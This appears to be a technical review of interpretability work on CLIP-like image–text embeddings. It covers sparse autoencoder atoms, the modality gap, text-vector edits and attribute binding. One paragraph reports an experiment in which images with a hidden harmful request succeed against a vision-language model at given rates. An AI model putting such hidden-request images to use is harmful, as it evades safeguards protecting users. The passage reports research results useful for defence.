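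The frequently used atoms are stable across training runs. When Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five autoencoders on SigLIP 2 from different random starting points, the average similarity between matched atoms was only 0.16, but it was 0.92 among the 512 atoms, out of 4,096, that had about 99% of the energy. Changing the mix of training data from five images per text to five texts per image altered how many atoms of each kind appeared, but the most energetic ones stayed much the same. Rare atoms, such as one for yaks, may not reappear in a second run, so an explanation that depends on one needs to be checked with a retrained autoencoder.

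An atom that is active only for images may still carry information that texts share. Papadimitriou and colleagues used each atom's direction to classify embeddings as images or texts, and many atoms did little better than chance. They attribute the one-sided activity to the cut-off that sets low scores to zero. Suppose the cut-off is 0.20, and an atom for "red" scores 0.22 on red photographs and 0.18 on captions that mention red. The atom is then active only for the photographs, although its direction hardly separates the modalities.

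Dhimoïla and colleagues therefore use "unimodal" and "bimodal" to describe when an atom is active, and "modality-specific" and "cross-modal" to describe the information it carries.

Papadimitriou and colleagues look for cross-modal information in unimodal atoms by computing a bridge score for every pair of atoms. The score is how strongly the two are active together, one in an image and the other in its caption, multiplied by the cosine between their directions. For example, an image atom for surfboards had high scores with a cluster of text atoms for related descriptions. Apart from any constant that the decoder adds, the scores of all pairs sum to the average inner product between a rebuilt image and its rebuilt caption, so each score measures how much that pair of atoms contributes to the similarity of matched images and captions.

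### Scoring coordinates instead of atoms

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, look for modality-specific content in the coordinates of the embedding. For each matched image and caption, they divide a coordinate's absolute value in the image embedding by the sum of its absolute values in the image and caption embeddings. They average this ratio over at least 10,000 pairs to get the coordinate's Modality Dominance Score. Coordinates more than one standard deviation above the mean score count as image-dominant, those more than one below it as text-dominant, and the rest as cross-modal. In their examples, one image-dominant feature responds to repeated patterns and one text-dominant feature responds to captions about affectionate couples.

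Deletion tests only weakly support these labels. Deleting the 426 image-dominant coordinates lowered image classification accuracy from 77.6% to 75.0%, while deleting 426 random coordinates lowered it to 75.7%. Deleting the 554 text-dominant coordinates lowered text classification accuracy from 71.3% to 68.3%, compared with 69.3% for 554 random ones. The counts are also puzzling, because they leave only 44 of the 1,024 coordinates as cross-modal, yet Yan and colleagues call these the majority. With cutoffs at one standard deviation, so few coordinates could fall in the middle only if nearly all the scores were close to one of two values.

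The score also mixes modality-specific information with the offset because its formula uses uncentered values. A coordinate that equals 0.3 in every image and stays near zero in every text would score close to 1, even though it wouldn't distinguish one image from another.

Text-dominant coordinates can also hold much of an image's meaning, as another experiment by Yan and colleagues suggests. They took images that carried a hidden harmful request and altered them so that selected coordinates matched those of a harmless image. The request succeeded against a vision-language model 73% of the time before the change, 63% after matching image-dominant coordinates and 25% after matching text-dominant ones.

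### The equal-energy assumption

Dhimoïla and colleagues start from an assumption about shared concepts. If pictures and captions both express "red", an atom for red should be equally active for both. They define an atom's energy as its mean squared activation and assume that, for every shared concept *k*,

average of *zₖ²* over images = average of *zₖ²* over texts

where *zₖ* is the atom's activation. An atom for bad cropping need not satisfy this.

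Their autoencoder uses matching pursuit, which repeatedly picks the atom that best matches the part of the embedding not yet explained, until it has 20 atoms. They add an alignment penalty to the usual loss, equal to −β times the average cosine similarity between the activations for an image and those for its caption, so the loss is lower when a matched pair uses the same atoms.

The penalty is stricter than the assumption, which requires only that an atom have equal energy in both modalities. An atom could meet that requirement by being active for half the images and for the captions of the other half. The penalty favours atoms that are active for both an image and its own caption.

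The weight β has a narrow useful range. In tests on CLIP, the penalty had almost no effect below 10⁻⁴. Above 10⁻³, some atoms became active for every input, which raises the cosine of every pair without describing any of them. Dhimoïla and colleagues choose the largest β that reduces the share of explained variance by less than 0.05, and report that no atoms are active for every input at that setting.

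They tested the method on artificial embeddings with known atoms and with cosines similar to CLIP's. In one version, each shared atom pointed in almost the same direction in both modalities. In the other, an atom's image and text directions had a cosine only 0.1 above the average for matched pairs, which violates the assumption. The table gives the matching accuracy, the average cosine between the activity of the learned and true atoms under the best possible pairing.

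| Artificial data | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption holds | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Assumption violated | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The penalty brought the dictionary much closer to the truth when the assumption held, though 0.52 is far from perfect. When it did not, the penalty made little difference and did not produce false shared atoms. Every autoencoder in the test explained at least 99% of the variance, so good reconstruction was not evidence that a dictionary was right.

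### Results on six encoders

Dhimoïla and colleagues then trained autoencoders with and without the penalty on a million LAION embeddings from each of six encoders. A few unimodal atoms had very high energy. The text atoms in this group had an average pairwise cosine of about 0.96. No two were ever active together, but nearly every caption activated one of them, so they are slight variations on one vector that nearly all caption embeddings contain. Images have a similar group of atoms, and the two groups together account for most of the offset.

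The other unimodal atoms vary with content. Image-only atoms respond to bad cropping, covers, logos, electronic devices, sports and famous people. Some text-only atoms respond to news or traditional holidays. Not all of these concepts are strictly modality-specific, because a caption can easily mention sports. An image-only atom for sports might represent something captions leave out, such as how a sports photograph is framed, or it might be one half of a concept the autoencoder has split in two.

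Dhimoïla and colleagues compared the bridge scores of pairs that include a bimodal atom with those of pairs of two unimodal atoms to find out which atoms produce the similarity between images and captions. The table converts their ratios into the share that involves a bimodal atom.

| Encoder | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, base | 25% | 81% |
| CLIP, large | 61% | 80% |
| OpenCLIP, base | 80% | 94% |
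| OpenCLIP, large | 90% | 94% |
| SigLIP | 58% | 69% |
| SigLIP 2 | 42% | 60% |

The ratio rose more than tenfold only for base CLIP, although the paper describes a rise of that size across models. In the other five encoders it rose by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9. The paper's claim that bimodal atoms carry "the entire cross-modal alignment signal" also seems too strong for SigLIP 2, where pairs of unimodal atoms contribute 40%.

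But some of that 40% may not help to match images with captions. The high-energy atoms are active for nearly every input, so they add about the same amount to a photograph's score with every caption. Bridge scores include this amount, even though retrieval depends on how the scores differ between captions. Testing retrieval after removing the unimodal atoms is therefore more informative than bridge scores.

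### Removing the unimodal atoms

The intervention rebuilds each embedding using only its bimodal atoms. Dhimoïla and colleagues count an atom as bimodal if between 5% and 95% of its energy comes from images. This definition is broad, but they say the exact limits matter little because most modality scores are near 0, 0.5 or 1.

They compared this with centering and with mean shifting, which moves both means to the point halfway between them. All three methods start from rebuilt embeddings. The table shows how often the right match came first among 256 candidates from LAION, averaged over searches for captions and searches for images.

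| Encoder | Rebuilt | Centered | Shifted | Unimodal atoms removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, base | 88.2% | 89.8% | 70.4% | 76.0% |
| CLIP, large | 90.9% | 91.7% | 79.8% | 89.1% |
| OpenCLIP, base | 95.2% | 95.1% | 91.3% | 93.3% |
| OpenCLIP, large | 96.4% | 96.6% | 93.5% | 96.4% |
| SigLIP | 90.7% | 92.1% | 82.7% | 90.1% |
| SigLIP 2 | 30.7% | 33.0% | 23.8% | 31.3% |

Removing unimodal atoms reduced performance far less than shifting did, but it never outperformed centering, and it lowered base CLIP's score by 12 points. The abstract's claim that removal closes the gap "without harming performance" therefore needs qualification. According to the appendix, recall is lower than with centering on smaller models and equivalent on larger ones. On COCO, however, removal lowered recall for all six encoders, by 3 to 10 points, while centering raised it slightly on average. Zero-shot accuracy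 on ImageNet fell by only one point for base CLIP and rose slightly for the other encoders.

The advantage of removal is that it mixes the two modalities well. Dhimoïla and colleagues measured this mixing on CLIP by computing the distance from every image and every caption to its tenth-nearest image, then using that distance to guess which embeddings were captions. A score of 0.5 means the guesses are no better than chance, and 1 means they separate captions from images perfectly.

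| Treatment | Nearest-neighbour test | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Centering | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Removing the component along the offset | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Deleting the coordinates that Schrodi and colleagues identified | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Removing unimodal atoms | 0.63 | 0.50 |

After centering, no linear classifier separates images from captions, but the distances between embeddings still distinguish them. This can happen when two groups have the same mean but spread out in different directions. For example, if images lay along one line through the origin and captions along another, a linear classifier would fail, yet most captions would be far from the nearest image.

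Removing atoms also worked better than centering on new data. Centering with means from LAION reduced the distance between base CLIP's image and text means on COCO from 0.81 to 0.35, while removing the atoms learned from LAION reduced it to 0.15. LAION's means don't fit COCO well, whereas the autoencoder can select different atoms for each new embedding.

The drop to 0.63 in the nearest-neighbour test is partly a result of the method. Dhimoïla and colleagues removed the atoms that only one modality uses, which was bound to make the remaining image and text embeddings more alike. Removing those atoms did not guarantee good retrieval, so the retrieval scores are better evidence that the bimodal atoms carry meaning.

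All these results are for embeddings rebuilt by the autoencoders, as Dhimoïla and colleagues acknowledge. With the penalty, the autoencoders explained between 74% and 89% of the variance. The part they missed clearly mattered, because zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell by 22 to 30 points before any atoms were removed (from 60% to 35% for base CLIP). The results can therefore show at most that the bimodal atoms carry all of the cross-modal signal that survives reconstruction. Subtracting the unimodal atoms from the original embedding would keep the part that the autoencoder missed, and would show whether the result also holds for the encoder's own output.

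### How far the penalty shapes the result

A penalty that favours shared atoms might produce them even if the encoder has no shared concepts. Against this, Dhimoïla and colleagues report that the penalty created no false shared atoms in the artificial data and had little effect on reconstruction. For base CLIP, the share of variance explained fell from 86% to 84%.

Their own comparison with other autoencoders shows that the penalty is not the only source of bimodal atoms. An ordinary top-*k* autoencoder, which keeps the *k* highest scores, lost only 5 points of recall on base CLIP when they removed its unimodal atoms, compared with 12 for the penalised autoencoder and 22 for matching pursuit without the penalty. Bimodal atoms can therefore support most of the retrieval without any penalty, although the top-*k* autoencoder also explained less of the variance (78%). The result also depends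 on the kind of autoencoder. In *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), matching pursuit without a penalty produced many more bimodal atoms than standard autoencoders did.

Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, argue that training for reconstruction alone causes much of the split. They prove that if matched pairs have positive cosines and a fully split dictionary describes them, another dictionary exists in which every matched pair shares some active atoms. But the proof allows one extra atom for every image–caption pair, so it doesn't show that a dictionary of reasonable size would work. They propose penalizing the sum over atoms of √(*zₖ²* + *wₖ²*), where *zₖ* and *wₖ* are atom *k*'s activations for the image and its caption. Two separate atoms with activation 1 add 2 to this sum, while one shared atom with activation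 1 for both the image and the caption adds only √2, or about 1.41.

*Sparse CLIP* (2026) reports that building sparsity into CLIP's training also gives mostly bimodal features. This shows that such a representation is possible, but it doesn't show how the original CLIP stores its concepts, because the training produces a new encoder.

In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) object that shared atoms misrepresent the encoders. They trained separate autoencoders on images and texts, then matched atoms whose activations rose and fell together across image–caption pairs. Even closely matched atoms pointed in different directions. For 65 human-labelled object categories in COCO, the cosine between the image and text atoms averaged about 0.49. This fits the low cosines that Schrodi and colleagues found between averaged image and text directions.

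Lee and colleagues also prove that a strong enough alignment penalty replaces a concept's separate image and text atoms with one atom halfway between their directions. For a single concept whose image and text directions have a cosine of ρ, this happens once the penalty's weight exceeds 2(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). The autoencoder then loses (1 − ρ)/2 of the concept's squared length, or about 26% at ρ = 0.49.

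At that cosine, the weight would have to exceed 0.68, while Dhimoïla and colleagues use about 10⁻⁴. The two papers scale their losses differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that such a small penalty would not force a single concept's directions together. But the proof assumes spare atoms. When thousands of concepts have to share a limited number of atoms, many dictionaries may fit almost equally well, and even a tiny penalty could determine which one is learned.

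Lee and colleagues used CLIP to search for the COCO caption that matched each image, comparing activations instead of reconstructed embeddings. The right caption came first for 6.1% of images without the penalty and 4.7% with it, but the second figure varied by about 1.9 points between runs, so it is unclear whether the penalty hurts retrieval. Matching the atoms of separate autoencoders after training raised the share to 16.0%, which is much stronger evidence for keeping the directions separate.

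Their model assumes that an image and its caption contain exactly the same concepts at the same strengths, so it cannot account for bad cropping or anything else that only one of them contains. Some of the difference in direction may therefore come from content that only the images contain. For instance, an image atom for "dog" could partly represent the lawns on which dogs often appear.

### One shared atom or two similar ones

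Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that pairs of unimodal atoms connect images with text. Dhimoïla and colleagues explicitly disagree and attribute the connection to bimodal atoms. Both descriptions can fit the same embeddings. Suppose a concept has the direction *p* in images and *q* in texts, with a cosine of 0.49. Let *s* be the direction halfway between them and *d* a direction perpendicular to *s*. Then

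*p* = 0.863*s* + 0.505*d*

*q* = 0.863*s* − 0.505*d*

One dictionary contains *p* and *q* as two unimodal atoms, with a bridge score that reflects their cosine. Another contains *s* as a bimodal atom, plus *d* for images and −*d* for texts. Both dictionaries give the same inner product, 0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49.

Removing the unimodal atoms eliminates the concept with the first dictionary, but with the second, *s* remains and the image and text match perfectly. Retrieval after removal therefore depends on the dictionary as well as the encoder, so good retrieval cannot prove that the encoder itself stores one shared direction.

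The large OpenCLIP model's results show that a dictionary with shared atoms can preserve nearly all the retrieval performance that remains after reconstruction. For base CLIP, the 12-point loss means that some unimodal atoms in the penalised dictionary still carry cross-modal information. Removing the bimodal atoms instead would show how well retrieval works with only the unimodal ones.

The choice affects how atoms are named in explanations. The captions that activate a bimodal atom can suggest its name, and an image atom can be given the name of its matched text atom. An atom for bad cropping has neither source, so a person has to look at the pictures that activate it most and decide what they have in common. Those pictures may share several properties, and changing the crop of a single photograph while keeping its subject would test whether the name is right.

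## Adding text vectors to image embeddings

A text direction can rank photographs by how blue they are even if it does not match how colour changes an image embedding. Ranking only requires blue photographs to score higher on average, which could happen because "blue" points partly towards sky and sea. Editing the embedding is a stricter test. If adding the text direction "blue" minus "red" to the image embedding of a red dress gives the embedding of the same dress in blue, the direction has a causal meaning, because it matches the change that recolouring the dress would make.

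### Words, instructions and differences

Researchers have added three kinds of text vector to image embeddings: a word such as "blue", an instruction such as "is not red but blue", and the difference between two matched texts, such as "a blue dress" minus "a red dress". Adding a word or an instruction also adds the mean text embedding to the image embedding, whereas taking the difference between two texts cancels it.

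Suppose an embedding space has three axes, for gap, red and blue. A photograph of a ruby is at (0.8, 0.6, 0) and one of a sapphire is at (0.8, 0, 0.6). The word "red" is at (−0.8, 0.6, 0) and "blue" is at (−0.8, 0, 0.6). Suppose also that "not" has no effect on the text embedding, so "is not red but blue" is at (−0.8, 0.42, 0.42).

| Added to the ruby | Result | Cosine with ruby | Cosine with sapphire |
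|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" | (0, 0.6, 0.6) | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| "is not red but blue" | (0, 1.02, 0.42) | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| "blue" minus "red" | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 | 1 |

Only adding the difference between text embeddings moves the ruby's image embedding to the sapphire. The other two additions change the embedding's position along the gap axis, and adding the instruction also moves it further toward red.

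Centring the word vector partly helps. If the text mean is (−0.8, 0.3, 0.3), the centred "blue" is (0, −0.3, 0.3). Adding it once gives (0.8, 0.3, 0.3), which is among the images but halfway between the two stones, and adding it twice gives the sapphire. This works only because red is the only other colour in the example. With a dozen colours in the reference set, adding the centred "blue" would subtract a little of each and leave most of the red.

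Real text encoders don't ignore "not" completely, but *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* reports an antonym test in which a word and its negation stayed similar even after centering. An instruction that contains "not red" therefore probably adds some red to the image.

After centering, the text vectors for antonyms are nearly perpendicular rather than opposite. Adding "new" to the embedding of a photograph of an old car would leave most of the "old" component in place, and subtracting "old" would not make the car new, so an edit has to do both.

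*Joint Visual-Textual Embedding for Multimodal Style Search* (2019) describes a fashion search system that adds the embeddings of desired words to the image embedding and subtracts those of undesired words. The system uses its own encoders. In CLIP, the same formula would cancel the text mean only if there were as many desired words as undesired ones. Asking for "long" and "blue" instead of "red" would add the text mean once, and listing only undesired words would subtract it once per word.

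### Four conditions for a successful edit

Let Δ_I be the change in the image embedding when the dress turns from red to blue, and Δ_T the difference between the two text embeddings. The edit adds λΔ_T, where λ is a scale the user chooses. The result matches the embedding of the blue dress only if four conditions hold.

**The two differences are parallel.** If their cosine is *c*, the best choice of λ still leaves the edited embedding at a distance of

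‖Δ_I‖ √(1 − *c*²)

from its target. Schrodi and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.39 between matching text and image directions in CLIP. At that value, the best possible edit removes only 8% of the distance to the target. Halving the distance would take a cosine of 0.87. Their directions ran from the average text or image to a concept, not from one colour to another, so the figure is only a guide. It does show how much more an edit demands than a ranking, for which any clearly positive cosine is useful.

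A composition test by Bhalla and colleagues suggests that no single λ, the scale applied to the text vector, can suit every picture. They placed two pictures on one canvas and found that its embedding was near the average of the pictures' separate embeddings. Swapping the first picture for another should then move the combined embedding only about half as far as it would if that picture stood alone. Similarly, a red car that fills the frame and a red car in a busy street would need different values of λ, even though "blue" minus "red" is the same vector for both.

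**The attribute is additive.** The change from red to white has to be the same vector for every object. Wine breaks this condition because white wine is pale yellow, so a direction learned from red and white shirts would give the wrong colour. Scenes with several objects break it more severely, because "blue" minus "red" doesn't specify which object should change.

Adding a text vector with a large λ can move the result away from real image embeddings, even when the text mean cancels. Two words whose embeddings have a cosine of 0.72, the average for antonyms, differ by a vector of length 0.75. If that vector is perpendicular to a photograph's embedding and λ is 3, the edited embedding has a cosine of about 0.41 with the original, which is lower than the average of 0.47 between two unrelated COCO photographs.

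### Word differences in image search

*Embedding Arithmetic of Multimodal Queries for Image Retrieval* (Couairon, Douze and colleagues, 2021) introduces SIMAT, a test of editing image embeddings by adding differences between word embeddings. SIMAT has 5,989 photographs, each labelled with a subject, a relation and an object, such as a man sitting on a chair. Each of its 17,996 queries replaces one of the three, for example "man" with "woman". The method adds the difference between the two words' embeddings to the photograph's embedding and retrieves the closest other photograph. A separate vision-language model then checks whether that photograph fits the changed caption.

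| Query | First result correct | At least one of five correct |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph plus word difference, λ = 1 | 15.9% | 39.2% |
| Photograph plus word difference, λ = 3 | 35.4% | 67.6% |
| Closest caption plus word difference | 39.7% | 71.0% |
| Changed caption | 65.9% | 95.6% |

The last row is an upper bound because its search uses the full description of the target. The edit achieves about a quarter of that at λ = 1 and just over half at λ = 3, as one would expect if only part of each text difference points along the matching image difference and the rest does not help.

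In the third row, the program replaces the photograph with the closest caption, edits the caption's embedding and then searches for photographs. This works better than editing the photograph's embedding, even though it loses whatever the caption leaves out and the caption may be wrong. The arithmetic seems more reliable when both vectors come from the text encoder.

Results from Couairon and colleagues support this. They trained a linear layer on top of each CLIP encoder, using COCO captions and no examples of edits. With these layers, adding word differences turned one caption into another correctly 82.4% of the time, but the score for photographs was 48.2%. When they replaced CLIP's text encoder with one built from simple word vectors, accuracy on captions rose to 94.4%, but the score for photographs stayed at 47.5%. Better arithmetic within text did not improve the image results, so the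 weak point is probably the match between text differences and image differences.

The extra training still raised the score at λ = 1 from 15.9% to 48.2%. Edits worked best at a temperature of 0.1, while matching images with captions worked best at 0.01, the value CLIP reached in its own training. Good retrieval therefore doesn't reliably indicate that the arithmetic works.

Vectors from single words may also be too crude. When Couairon and colleagues averaged the differences between whole captions in which only the relevant word changed, the score reached 53.5% at λ = 1.5. They took these captions from the test, so the gain may be smaller with other captions.

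Fahim and colleagues used SIMAT to compare training losses. CLIP scored 36.0 at λ = 1 after further training with its ordinary loss, and losses that narrow the modality gap improved this by 18%. The smaller offset between text and image embeddings cannot be the direct cause. Moving every text embedding by the same vector leaves all differences between texts unchanged, and SIMAT compares the edited embedding only with other images. The improvement must come from something else the new losses changed, such as the directions of the differences between texts or the spread of the image embeddings.

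### Editing faces

In *DeltaEdit*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2023) built a network that edits pictures of faces. It takes a photograph and the difference between two CLIP embeddings, and predicts how to adjust the settings of StyleGAN, an image generator. They trained it on pairs of photographs, without text. To edit a face, they replaced the difference between image embeddings with a difference between text embeddings, such as "face with smile" minus "face".

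In a simpler version, the mean does not cancel. Lyu and colleagues first trained a network on the embedding of the target photograph itself and then gave it a text embedding. The network had never seen an input from the text region, and it produced an average face with the requested attribute, whatever face they started from. When the inputs were differences between embeddings, most of the face's individual features survived.

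Their prompts also show that the difference between two text vectors has the effect the algebra predicts. When both texts mentioned bangs and only the second mentioned black hair, only the hair colour changed. When they subtracted "face is sad" and added "face with bangs", the face gained bangs and looked happier.

The two texts also have to match in everything except the attribute. When "church" replaced "face" as the subtracted text, the edit failed, even though the text mean cancels just as well.

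Lyu and colleagues say that image and text differences are much better aligned than the embeddings themselves. Their direct evidence is a two-dimensional plot in which the two sets of differences overlap. This evidence is weak because differences between randomly chosen items average to zero in both modalities, so the two sets would share a centre even if no text difference were parallel to its image counterpart. The paper does not report the cosine between matched differences, which would settle the question.

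The edited faces are better evidence. Forty people compared them with faces edited by an earlier method, StyleCLIP, at three strengths, and chose the new method as the most accurate 62% of the time. StyleCLIP needed a strength of 1 for "big eyes" and 4 for "black clothes", whereas the new network needed no such tuning. But the network does more than add vectors. It can learn how far to move for each kind of difference, and a further step blocks changes to generator settings that have little to do with the text. Its success shows that text differences carry usable information about image differences, but not that the two are equal.

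### Instructions and shared atoms

Dhimoïla and colleagues tested edits on FashionIQ, a dataset of clothing photographs that pairs each source picture with a target picture and a sentence describing how they differ. They illustrate the idea with the instruction "is not red but blue", which turns a ruby into a sapphire. In the experiment, the added vector is the embedding of the instruction, averaged over several wordings where the dataset has them, so it lies in the text region and contains the text mean. Their diagram labels the added vector "Text + Blue − Red", which makes it look like a difference.

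They compared adding the whole instruction to the source image with adding only the instruction's bimodal atoms, the learned vectors that are active for both images and texts. They then used a nearest-neighbour test, as they had with captions, to see whether the edited embeddings could be told apart from those of real target images. The out-of-distribution score is the test's accuracy, so 0.5 means the two groups are indistinguishable. The retrieval score is the average of the share of searches that found the right picture in the first 10 results and the share that found it in the first 50.

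| Encoder | Out-of-distribution score, whole instruction | Bimodal atoms only | Retrieval, source image alone | Whole instruction | Bimodal atoms only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, base | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.567 | 0.681 | 0.683 |
| CLIP, large | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.630 | 0.743 | 0.750 |
| OpenCLIP, base | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.647 | 0.788 | 0.790 |
| OpenCLIP, large | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.669 | 0.818 | 0.820 |
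| SigLIP | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.686 | 0.794 | 0.812 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.683 | 0.787 | 0.798 |

The edited embeddings came much closer to real images with every encoder, though none reached 0.5. For base CLIP, the main text gives 0.77 and the appendix 0.63, so the size of its improvement is uncertain. Retrieval gained only 0.002 to 0.018, although the abstract mentions "improved retrieval".

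CLIP's cosine similarities on COCO explain why adding the embedding of the whole instruction gives a result so far from real images. When the embeddings of a photograph and an unrelated caption are added, the sum has an average cosine of 0.41 with other photographs and 0.44 with other captions. For a real photograph, the averages are 0.47 with other photographs and 0.15 with captions. The sum therefore lies between the image and text regions, about equally close to both.

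The same addition does little harm to retrieval because the text mean adds nearly the same amount to every candidate's score, with only a small term that depends on the image. A search with an edited embedding can therefore return the right picture even if the edited embedding doesn't resemble that of any picture. This may be good enough for a search engine, but an explanation meant to show what the encoder would produce for a blue stone also needs the out-of-distribution test.

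Whether the bimodal atoms are responsible for the improvement is less clear. The strongest text-only atoms are slight variations on one vector that nearly all captions contain, so removing them resembles subtracting the text mean. Dhimoïla and colleagues did not test subtracting the mean from the instruction. On the COCO figures, subtracting it from the caption would lower the sum's cosine with other captions from 0.44 to 0.12, close to the value for a real photograph. The sum's cosine with other photographs would be 0.39, still below 0.47, because the added content makes the embedding more unusual than most.

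Removing atoms also shortens the added vector, which keeps the result nearer to the source embedding, which comes from a real image. Scaling down the instruction vector would have a similar effect. The shorter vector still carried useful content, since retrieval scores stayed well above those of the source image alone. Comparing centred instructions, shortened instructions and bimodal atoms would show how much each change contributes.

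The atoms don't solve the problem with "not" either. In the paper's formulas, the shared content of a caption is a sum of atoms with non-negative weights, so an atom for red can add red to the ruby or do nothing, but it cannot remove it. Unless the blue atom points away from red, the edited embedding should describe a stone that is both red and blue. Subtracting the bimodal part of "a red stone" from the bimodal part of "a blue stone" would avoid this, and measuring the edited embedding along "red" would show whether it had worked.

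### Which colour belongs to which object

If embeddings were purely additive, a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle and a picture of a blue square and an orange triangle would have the same embedding, because both contain the same four concepts. Linking each attribute to its object is called attribute binding. CLIP had seemed unable to do this, since it often can't tell which of two captions with swapped colours fits a picture.

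Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, tested whether image and text embeddings each contain information about which colour belongs to which object. They used computer-generated scenes of two coloured objects from CLEVR, which contains cubes, spheres and cylinders, and PUG:SPARE, which contains animals. For each kind of object, they trained one linear classifier to predict which of eight colours it had from the scene's embedding, and another to predict this from the caption's embedding. They tested the classifiers on combinations of objects and colours that were not in the training scenes.

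| Test on the large CLIP model | CLEVR | PUG:SPARE |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of a given object, from the image | 96% | 95% |
| Colour of a given object, from the caption | 100% | 100% |
| Choice between right and swapped caption | 58% | 50% |
| The same choice after a linear map on the text | 95% | 94% |

If the embeddings encoded only which two colours are in a CLEVR scene, and not which object has which colour, a classifier could reach about 56% accuracy. Both objects have the same colour in one scene out of eight, and a guess is right half the time in the rest. The classifiers did far better, so both kinds of embedding also encode which object has which colour. In a harder test, a linear classifier had to detect one red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. It was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects in the scene, while comparing the image with captions did no better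 than guessing.

The information is lost only when the two modalities are compared. Koishigarina and colleagues measured the mismatch as the cosine between the weights of the image classifiers and those of the text classifiers, which was 0.20 on CLEVR and 0.09 on PUG:SPARE. Classifier weights also depend on how the embeddings vary in other respects, so these values may understate how parallel the differences are.

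They then trained a matrix *A* that multiplies every text embedding, and left both encoders unchanged. They trained it to make an image's similarity high with its own caption and low with captions whose colours were swapped. The cosine between the classifiers' weights rose to 0.75 on CLEVR and 0.65 on PUG:SPARE, and accuracy in choosing between captions became almost perfect.

Centering cannot do the same. Let *y₁* and *y₂* be the right and the swapped caption. After both modalities are centred, and before any rescaling, the difference between their scores is

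(*x* − *x̄*) *·* (*y₁* − *y₂*) = *x ·* (*y₁* − *y₂*) − *x̄ ·* (*y₁* − *y₂*)

The text mean cancels, and the image mean contributes a number that is the same for every picture. Subtracting that number can correct a constant preference for one of the two captions, and such a preference could by itself push accuracy towards 50%. But the subtraction doesn't change the direction of *y₁* − *y₂*. If that direction has almost nothing to do with how images encode binding, no constant can make it useful. The matrix replaces *y₁* − *y₂* with *A*(*y₁* − *y₂*), which can point in a different direction.

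Koishigarina and colleagues did not test centering, so a constant preference could still explain part of the failure, but the low cosines suggest that direction is the larger problem. After the mapping, accuracy on CLEVR rose from 58% to 95% even though the distance between the image and text means grew slightly, so the improvement did not come from a smaller offset.

The map also helped with real photographs. A map trained on COCO raised a small CLIP model's accuracy from 63% to 82% on a benchmark where the model chooses which of two captions correctly describes the relation between objects. But it lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 56% to 46%, which suggests that a text direction that is better for describing pairs of objects can be worse for naming a single object.

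The map's accuracy also depended on whether the colour-shape pairs appeared in training. It was 94% when every pair appeared somewhere in the training scenes, but only 1.3% on scenes with pairs that had been left out, such as brown cubes. The map therefore does not seem to learn a general rule for attaching colours to shapes, possibly because the encoders represent "brown cube" partly as a concept of its own, separate from "brown" and "cube".

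Explanations that list single words can't show which color belongs to which shape. "Orange", "blue", "square" and "triangle" describe an orange square with a blue triangle just as well as a blue square with an orange triangle, whatever weights they get. A dictionary with phrases such as "orange square" could in principle distinguish the two scenes, but only if the phrase's text direction matched the image direction for that color and shape, and the evidence suggests that it usually doesn't in CLIP's original space. Edits have the same problem. Adding "blue square" minus "orange square" should change only the square, but it may well make the whole scene bluer.
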